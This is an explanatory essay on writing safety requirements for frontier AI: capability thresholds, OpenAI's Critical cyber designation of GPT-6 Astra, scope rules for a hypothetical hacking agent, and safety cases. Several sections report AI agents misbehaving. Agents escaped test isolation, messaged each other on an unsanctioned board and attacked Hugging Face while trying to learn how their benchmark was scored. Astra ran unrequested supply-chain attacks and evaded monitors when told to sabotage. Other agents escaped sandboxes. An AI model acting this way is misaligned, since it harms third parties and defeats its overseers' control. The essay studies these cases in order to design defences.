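Developers of the most capable models write many of their limits in an if-then form: if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will apply certain safeguards. The "if" part is a capability threshold. Developers base these limits on abilities because abilities are easier to test than the harm criminals will do with a model. The developer describes the ability in advance, so the requirement can cover something no model has ever done.

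### Writing the "if" and the "then"

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a version based partly on risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The developer picks a measurable sign of risk, such as a test result, and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If the sign passes a set level, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, the developer pauses. The developer should also explain why meeting that standard would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

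For the model inside the example agent, the AI developer might write: "If the model can find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in at least three of ten fully updated server programs, with no help after the first instruction, the developer shall offer the model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity it has checked, and shall monitor every run."

This test gives little warning, because a model that is nearly good enough might still score zero. The developer also needs an easier test, such as exploiting weaknesses that are already public, with a warning level that leaves time to build the safeguards. Suppose it uses AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks and sets the threshold at 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months and the safeguards take six months to build, then

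warning level = 40 / 2^(6/4) ≈ 14 hours

If the developer tests only every two months, a model could pass the warning level almost two months before anyone noticed, so the level has to drop to 40 / 2^(8/4) = 10 hours. Both figures assume steady progress. A large jump between models, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range, can use up the whole warning period at once.

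### Which abilities get a threshold

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions for tracking a capability. The harm it could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework itself defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

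The example agent could shut down a hospital's network without coming close to meeting that definition. The security firm therefore can't use the AI developer's thresholds in place of its own requirements.

Thresholds also have the same limitation as hazard analysis, since nobody can describe an ability they haven't thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they studied had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

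### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to write thresholds of this kind, which the European Commission calls "systemic risk tiers". Under Measure 4.1, developers must define measurable tiers in terms of a model's capabilities. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin when they apply the tiers.

The rule about an unreached tier stops a developer from running out of thresholds. If a model passed the highest tier in the document, the developer would have no written limit for the next model and would have to invent one under commercial pressure.

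The developer must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates, but the developer must explain its assumptions. Regulators can later compare the estimate with what happened. A developer that expected to reach a tier in 2029 and reached it in 2026 probably needs a wider margin.

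But developers choose the tiers, and a developer could argue that a tier is measurable if experts can judge whether a model has reached it. OpenAI also covers its duties under EU law in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so thresholds in the two documents may not match.

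### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI has two levels for each area. In cybersecurity, a model reaches a level by meeting either of two descriptions. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a weakness the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First description | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and builds zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention |
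| Second description | Automates the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in real operations | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| Danger | Many more attacks of existing kinds | A new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent" |
| Response | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |

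Two engineers could disagree about how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened". To reduce such disagreement, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. A score above a threshold suggests that the model may have reached the capability level. OpenAI then checks the result with slower work, such as having human experts try to get the best performance they can from the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

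### How Astra became the first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

Six months later, OpenAI was testing Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, after a few days of internal tests and based on expert opinion, the company concluded it could not rule out Critical ability. The announcement gave no scores. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out, this was a preliminary assessment and not a classification. OpenAI nevertheless tightened the isolation of its test environments, paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls, and began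 monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and published some of the evidence:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks.
- OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those weaknesses in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day weaknesses that it discovered during the test.
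- In work led by experts, Astra found unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser and built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several weaknesses to turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

The perfect score was the least useful of these results, because a model that has reached High and one that has reached Critical could both score 100 per cent on known weaknesses. The expert work is much closer to what the Critical threshold describes, but the published examples come from one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have further results, but a strict reader could deny from these alone that Astra had attacked "many" critical systems. The company still seems right to have made the designation, because waiting for more examples would have delayed the safeguards.

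Neither announcement names the people who made the decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Financial Times claim that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The terms of release

OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough to release it with limits on its hacking abilities. A small group of testers would get the most advanced functions first, and more defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI would also refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

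In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, so OpenAI relies on other safeguards, including software that checks the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also ran tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none, although AISI later found more unsanctioned attacks by Astra in a different simulation.

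These terms would affect the security firm if it built the example agent on Astra. OpenAI warns that its monitor may stop legitimate security work, and when it does, a task running through OpenAI's API ends. The firm would need a new requirement, such as "If a run stops without warning, the agent's tools shall close every connection that the agent opened."

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. An outside critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. But according to Axios, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching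 the Critical thresholds.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this was the halt required by the framework depends on when the rule began to apply. In August OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical ability, and by the time it designated Astra in September it judged the safeguards sufficient.

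OpenAI's actions fit the purpose of the rule, but an outsider can't check whether they met it. The safeguards in the September announcement are meant to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks and to contain unauthorised actions by the model, but the announcement sets no pass mark for either aim. The new monitoring rules for training and testing are easier to check. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

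That monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a serious weakness of the if-then form, because a safeguard that depends on a threshold doesn't protect anyone from an ability the developer hasn't noticed. Basic safeguards that are easy to run should therefore apply to every model, with thresholds reserved for more burdensome ones. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access.

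### What will replace the old thresholds?

OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the start of December 2026, so the 2025 wording of High and Critical remained the latest available. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back.

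On 30 November OpenAI went further, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

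perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity usually changes gradually as models improve, so it could give earlier warning than a test with a single final goal. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits the values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. A perplexity of 4 with four-character tokens represents the same skill per character as a perplexity of 16 with eight-character tokens. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published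 figures. Giving the example agent better hacking tools would also make it more dangerous without changing its model's perplexity.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic also describes abilities in advance. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry divide the risk in a similar way.

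The two companies differ more on AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the speed of progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is that a model delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If AI tripled the speed of research, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet this test. OpenAI's other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, has no numerical threshold.

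Both speed thresholds are more exact than "many hardened systems", but a developer can confirm a sustained change only after it has happened. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure of a fivefold increase, it would make 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time, or six months' worth with a doubling. OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator", so developers need other tests that give earlier warning.

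### Shown to reach, or not ruled out

The decisions about GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra raise the question of who bears the burden of proof. A developer can apply safeguards only when tests show that a model has reached a threshold, or whenever tests fail to rule that out. Suppose the threshold is success in 10 per cent of attempts at a difficult attack, and a model succeeds in 3 of 60. The best estimate of its success rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 14 per cent. Because the interval includes 10 per cent, the developer would apply safeguards under the second rule but not the first.

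If the developer runs 200 attempts and the model succeeds in 10, the estimate is still 5 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 2 to 9 per cent. The developer can now rule out that the model has reached the threshold, at least with the tools used in the test.

A developer that has to act only when a model is "shown to reach" a threshold gains nothing from thorough testing, as with a cap on a benchmark score. If it has to act whenever it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it has a reason to test properly, because poor testing leads to costly safeguards. This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer when a system has no predecessor and evidence about it is scarce.

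Taken literally, though, "cannot be ruled out" could cover almost every strong model. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding better tools and methods. A usable requirement therefore has to state what evidence would show that a model hasn't reached the threshold, such as repeated failure at easier steps that any such attack would need. OpenAI's framework doesn't set such a test, so the company's caution over Astra was largely voluntary, and a less careful developer could have chosen differently.

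### How specific are developers' frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100 per cent, if the commitment was exemplary. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
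|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The ceiling on scores is lowest for the part that contains thresholds, so a company can't fix this weakness just by copying its competitors. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable numerical or descriptive condition.

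The study grades what companies have written, so a company with good private practices and a short document would score badly. A company could also score well with a threshold far too high. The criteria come from an earlier proposal led by one of the researchers, and the team describes them as an aspiration for a young industry. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The exact ranking therefore matters less than the finding that even the highest-scoring framework got about a third of the marks.

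### Why developers prefer words to numbers

OpenAI's stated reason is that test results need interpretation. It uses "holistic judgment" that accounts for how sound each test was, and it expects test methods to keep improving. ExploitBench supports this argument, because if OpenAI had defined Critical as 90 per cent on that benchmark, a model could have met that definition by reproducing published weaknesses from memory.

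Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this legal risk but consider it part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

The technical argument is convincing for the description of the ability but not for the tests. A developer can keep "many hardened systems" as the threshold and publish a dated list of the current tests, the scores that trigger a deeper investigation, and the number of systems that would count as "many". It could then replace a saturated or leaked test without changing the threshold. OpenAI already sets scores in advance for its automated tests. Publishing those scores wouldn't spoil a test, as publishing its tasks might.

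Published numbers would also make it easier to see when a company moves a threshold that its model is about to cross. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which, according to Stelling and colleagues, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The final framework in August left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and there may have been good reasons to change them.

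The EU Code requires developers to record and explain changes to their thresholds, but that alone wouldn't stop a developer from loosening one to suit itself. The developer of the example agent could add a rule that "a looser threshold shall apply only to models whose training starts after the change". If a threshold proved plainly wrong, the developer could ask an independent reviewer to approve an exception, rather than decide for itself while a finished model is waiting for release.

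## Can requirements limit what an agent does rather than what it is able to do?

Customers pay the security firm for an agent that can break into networks. The AI developer's capability thresholds don't govern how the agent uses that ability, so the firm needs requirements on what the agent does.

Requirements can limit what an agent does, for example by defining its authorised scope. Permissions determine what the agent's accounts and tools can technically do. Approval rules name the actions that need consent from a person or a separate program. Isolation restricts what the agent can reach from the computer it runs on, including the internet and other agents.

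Problems arise when an agent is able to do more than its requirements allow. Suppose a customer leaves the payroll server off the scope list but gives the agent an account that can open it. Then only the agent's reading of the list keeps it out of payroll. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, OpenAI advises users of GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for authorised security work, to isolate the agent, define the systems it may use and the actions it may take, and decide which actions need a person's approval. Software can check the other actions. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI has urged security customers of its Codex programming agent to switch from full access to a mode that reviews the agent's actions automatically.

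### Which rules can software enforce?

For some rules, ordinary code can make a violation impossible. For example, before an airline's AI agent cancels a ticket, a short program can check that the ticket belongs to the customer making the request. If it doesn't, the cancellation fails whatever the agent has concluded. Hong and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails. Other guardrails use a second AI model to judge the agent's actions, which makes violations rarer but can't rule them out.

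The team examined 126 security and safety rules for three agents and judged that software could enforce 93 of them (74 per cent). All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing two account numbers or making the user press a confirmation button. The team then ran the agents with the rules written into their instructions, first without enforcement and then with it:

| Agent and model | Rules that software could enforce | Runs that broke such a rule without enforcement | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
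|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With enforcement, no run could break these rules. The agents also completed more tasks in every comparison, although the airline agent's gains were small enough to be luck. Hong and colleagues suggest that enforcement helps because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining which rule it was about to break, and can then try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result.

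Limiting the tools had a separate effect on rule-breaking. The medical agent broke rules in 23 per cent of runs with eight narrow tools and 39 per cent with two general ones. It completed 59 per cent of tasks with the narrow tools and 64 per cent with the general ones, so narrow tools may slightly reduce task completion. When simulated users tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, it did so in 62 per cent of runs with the narrow tools and 78 per cent with the general ones.

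The 74 per cent figure gives every rule equal weight, and the remaining rules may include some of the most important. They mainly cover tone, not making things up, following steps in order and common sense. A developer can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that software can enforce it. For example, "Offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks" could become a block on the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". The tool would then stay blocked for a customer who asked for "my money back", so the developer has to decide whether certain enforcement is worth such errors.

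All three agents had short lists of tools, whereas the example agent has a command line. No program can predict what every command will do, but a program can check where each connection goes, whichever command opened it. Software can therefore enforce the limits on which machines the agent contacts and where it sends files. The ban on changing data is harder to enforce, because once the agent has broken into a machine, it has whatever powers the weakness gave it, and the firm's permission settings no longer apply. From then on, the ban depends mostly on the agent's judgement.

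### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack in an environment it described as highly isolated (OpenAI, 2026). It had turned off its production classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous activity, so the isolation had to contain almost anything the models might do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents attacked it over six days, according to METR's findings in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned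 message board.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. According to OpenAI's early account, relayed by Business Standard, they were trying to get the solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. METR (August 2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, the agents went outside their scope to pursue the task OpenAI had given them, so a requirement aimed only at malicious users would not have covered this behavior.

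A requirement that applied only on release would not have covered the Hugging Face incident either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main driver as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

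In passages of the report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when it runs with ChatGPT's software and instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that the same model can behave 100 times worse when somebody changes its instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic action review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is weaker evidence than a live trial, because people will end up ignoring a reviewer that also flags too many harmless actions.

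The requirements that followed apply inside the company as well as to customers. Besides the stricter monitoring and isolation of August, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new rule that employees may use a new Astra model as a coding agent only after it has passed tests of whether it acts as its developers intend and gone through a period of restricted use. Even so, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September after more incidents with agents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

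The message board suggests one more requirement for the example agent: separate runs shall have no shared storage or other means of contacting each other. Otherwise an agent working for one customer could pass on what it had learned about another.

### How often do agents leave their scope?

OpenAI modelled a new test on the incident. The ExploitGym Honeypot gives an agent a hacking task, puts a tempting service outside the authorised scope, and counts how often the agent exploits that service. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised security testing. The security firm might rent a model like this. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model stayed in scope in 99.93 per cent of tests without the safety instructions it would have when deployed,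 and in 100 per cent with them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, stayed in scope in 94.49 per cent of tests without them.

Out-of-scope runs fell almost 80-fold, from 5.51 to 0.07 per cent. But independent verification of the model's results is limited, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

If all of the example agent's million yearly runs were as tempting as this test, 0.07 per cent would mean 700 runs a year outside the scope. That is seven times the limit of 1 in 10,000 the firm calculated for an agent behind a barrier. If only one run in 1,000 were as tempting, the rate would be 7 in 10 million, far below the limit. The firm can't use OpenAI's figure until it knows how often its customers' networks contain similar temptations. The score of 100 per cent is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, since even 1,000 clean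 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000 runs outside the scope.

AISI's tests were less reassuring. In July 2026 it ran a cyber exercise 122 times in which agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag". AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers and left internet access on. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulation, but it identified 19 events in which they acted outside it. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. One run can produce several events, so the share of runs that went wrong isn't necessarily 19 out of 122.

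In September AISI reported on a pre-release version of Astra. This time the agents had no internet access and AISI simulated every outside system, again with OpenAI's classifiers off. The agents received a summary of earlier failed attempts at their task. In some runs they then carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target depends on), although nobody had asked for one and the software was out of scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

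This seems to contradict OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping to its scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. The tests differ in two ways that could explain the gap. First, AISI's agents knew that the obvious approaches had failed, whereas most programming tasks can be finished honestly. An agent might behave better in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck. Second, AISI's figure counts completed attacks:

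completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while Astra nearly always succeeded, they would carry out successful attacks in about 6 and 29 per cent of runs respectively. Astra would then be more skilled but no more willing to attack. The difference would still matter to the owner of the software, but a firm that wants to measure conduct should count attempts, because counting only successes would make an agent that tries and fails look compliant.

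According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra justified its actions by saying that the attack was harmless or that nobody had prohibited it. A requirement that lists the permitted systems and forbids all others rules out the second excuse. A list of prohibited systems leaves room for it, because nobody can list every system in the world.

### A release that OpenAI called off

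Conduct has since become a reason to hold back a finished model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites a late-September Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found.

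The decision is good evidence that a developer can apply a requirement on conduct even when doing so is expensive. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was already on sale, and OpenAI could have argued that the new model was no worse. But another company couldn't apply "did not reliably stay within its scope" as a standard, because two engineers could disagree about whether a rate of 0.07 per cent counts as reliable.

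### Why a low rate may not last

For new systems, scope rules have an advantage over the other methods because they directly describe what people want and, unlike benchmark scores, don't become obsolete when models improve. The difficulty is showing that an agent will follow them.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The Honeypot test imitates the same incident, so the model may have learned to respect boundaries in general or only to recognise that situation. Evaluation awareness adds to the doubt. In September, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, so monitoring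 in service may not catch everything that testing missed.

Attackers are another reason to expect higher rates in use. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to redirect it with malicious instructions in third-party material, up from 96.23 per cent for the previous model. If an attacker hid 1,000 such instructions in a customer's files, and each had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88 per cent.

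Enforcing a limit with software avoids much of this uncertainty, but only while the agent can't get past the software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI patched software and tightened its network restrictions as a result. A limit on what an agent does therefore always depends partly on what the agent is able to do, so the firm has to test its barrier against each new model.

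A scope rule also doesn't protect against a customer with bad intentions. A criminal could license the example agent, list a hospital's network as his own, and have the agent attack the hospital without leaving its scope. Business Standard reports that OpenAI restricts its cyber models to approved users, with identity checks and legal attestations. The firm needs similar checks, so requirements on conduct can supplement limits on access but can't replace them.

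### Scope for open-ended tasks

For a general assistant, even writing the scope is hard. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that a user in Australia asked an AI assistant to get a place in a full gym class, and the assistant did so by exploiting a weakness in the booking system. The user had authorised a booking and probably never thought about hacking. "Use only the functions that the gym offers to its customers" would have covered this case, but the same assistant may next file a tax return or argue with a landlord, and software can't always determine which functions a system's owner meant to offer.

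Experts find this difficult even for narrower agents, and adding rules won't make up for a task without clear limits. In a benchmark for sales software, Hong and colleagues found one task that requires the agent to refuse a question as a breach of privacy and another that requires it to answer a nearly identical question. For the medical agent, they used an automated version of STPA and got 5,138 candidate requirements, though a sample suggested that many overlapped.

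This objection seems to me decisive against relying on scope alone for general assistants, but manageable for the example agent, which works on a network whose owner can list what is on it.

### The scope requirement for the example agent

The firm could write the requirement in six clauses:

1. Before each run, the customer shall list the machines, accounts and actions that the agent may use, and shall show that it owns each machine or has the owner's written consent. Everything else is outside the authorised scope.
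2. No login, link or weakness that the agent discovers during a run shall extend the scope.
3. The agent shall be able to check any address against the list. Software that the agent can't change shall block every connection to an unlisted address and stop the run at the first attempt.
4. The agent shall obtain the security team's approval before trying to break into any machine that the customer has marked as sensitive.
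5. After breaking into a machine, the agent shall record which machine and account it has reached, then disconnect. It shall not change or delete data.
6. The computer that runs the agent shall have no route to the internet, except to the AI developer's model, and no route to other customers' runs.

Hong and colleagues' agents did better because they could try again after a block, but repeated attempts make a barrier much weaker. The third clause resolves this conflict by having the agent check the list, which gives it the same information without letting it probe anything. The fifth clause replaces "far enough to prove that a weakness is real", which depends on judgement, with a stopping point that an engineer can find in the logs. The drawback is that the customer won't learn what an attacker could have reached from that machine.

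For the acceptance criterion, the firm should test the agent and the barrier separately. Hong and colleagues measured violations by setting their guardrails to record forbidden actions without blocking them, and the firm can do the same on the test network required by its hazard analysis. In some runs, every permitted route should fail, because AISI's results suggest that this is when agents stray. The agent passes if it makes no attempt to leave its scope in 30,000 runs, and the barrier passes if it stops 3,000 deliberate attempts. The firm would have to repeat both tests after any change to the model, tools or instructions, because OpenAI's models varied so much with the set-up around them.

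## Can a reasoned argument and staged release replace fixed requirements?

The security firm has a scope requirement in six clauses and a test for it, but somebody still has to explain why an agent that passes is safe enough for a hospital. Engineers call that explanation a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator or company board sets the goal, and the developer chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

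Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters in the 1980s. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the change. Detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing technology, and the company that builds a system is best placed to work out how to make it safe. Both reasons are stronger when a system has no predecessor.

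Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch for a general-purpose model, the objective is that the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in 10 million a year. Confirming that by observation would take about 30 million years without such an event, so the case has to rely mostly on argument. Under the sketch, the case expires and the developer must write a new one once the model has improved by more than a year's expected gains from better tools and prompts, or has had further training beyond a set amount.

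A frontier safety framework covers all of a company's models, whereas a safety case covers one system. The case also has to justify the framework, so a developer that says its model is below the framework's threshold must also explain why models below that threshold are safe enough.

### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues published a template for the simplest kind of safety case, an inability argument, and applied it to hacking. The developer claims that its model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyber-attacks, and breaks this claim into narrower ones about risk models, proxy tasks (tests that stand in for real attacks), test settings and results.

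A defeater is a reason why a step in the argument might fail even if the evidence for it is accurate. For the model inside the example agent, the AI developer might fill in the template like this:

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list covers every way the model could cause serious cyber harm | Records of past attacks, interviews with experts | An agent attacks somebody without being asked |
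| Proxy tasks | A model able to cause that harm could also complete these tasks | A breakdown of real attacks into steps | Attackers can succeed by an easier route |
| Test settings | The tests bring out the most the model can do | Tools, token limits and number of attempts | The model holds back, or better tools appear |
| Results | The model fails the tasks | Test logs | A later version succeeds |

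The argument combines the rows. If the list is complete, the tasks are necessary steps toward the harm, and the model fails them under thorough testing, then it can't cause the harm.

Developers of the strongest models of 2026 can no longer argue that their models are unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so they have to argue that their safeguards work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in every run it finished, and OpenAI has classed it as Critical in cybersecurity.

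Events also exposed weaknesses in the earlier steps. The Hugging Face incident is a defeater for any list of risks that contains only human attackers. The best example of a weakness in the proxy tasks is in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. If Google had relied on Gemini failing to build sophisticated exploits, it would have overlooked these methods.

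Some of AISI's scores rose with the token limit, and nobody knows where they would stop rising. This weakens the third step but doesn't refute it. The logic still holds for models weak enough to fail a screen of easy hacking tasks, although such a model might not be able to do the example agent's job.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper from the University of York, faults the template for supporting the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. A result such as "The model failed 40 tasks" covers only those tasks, so the reader has to supply the reasoning that connects it to attacks nobody has invented yet. "No risk" is also a stronger claim than any set of tests could establish.

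### From the model to the whole system

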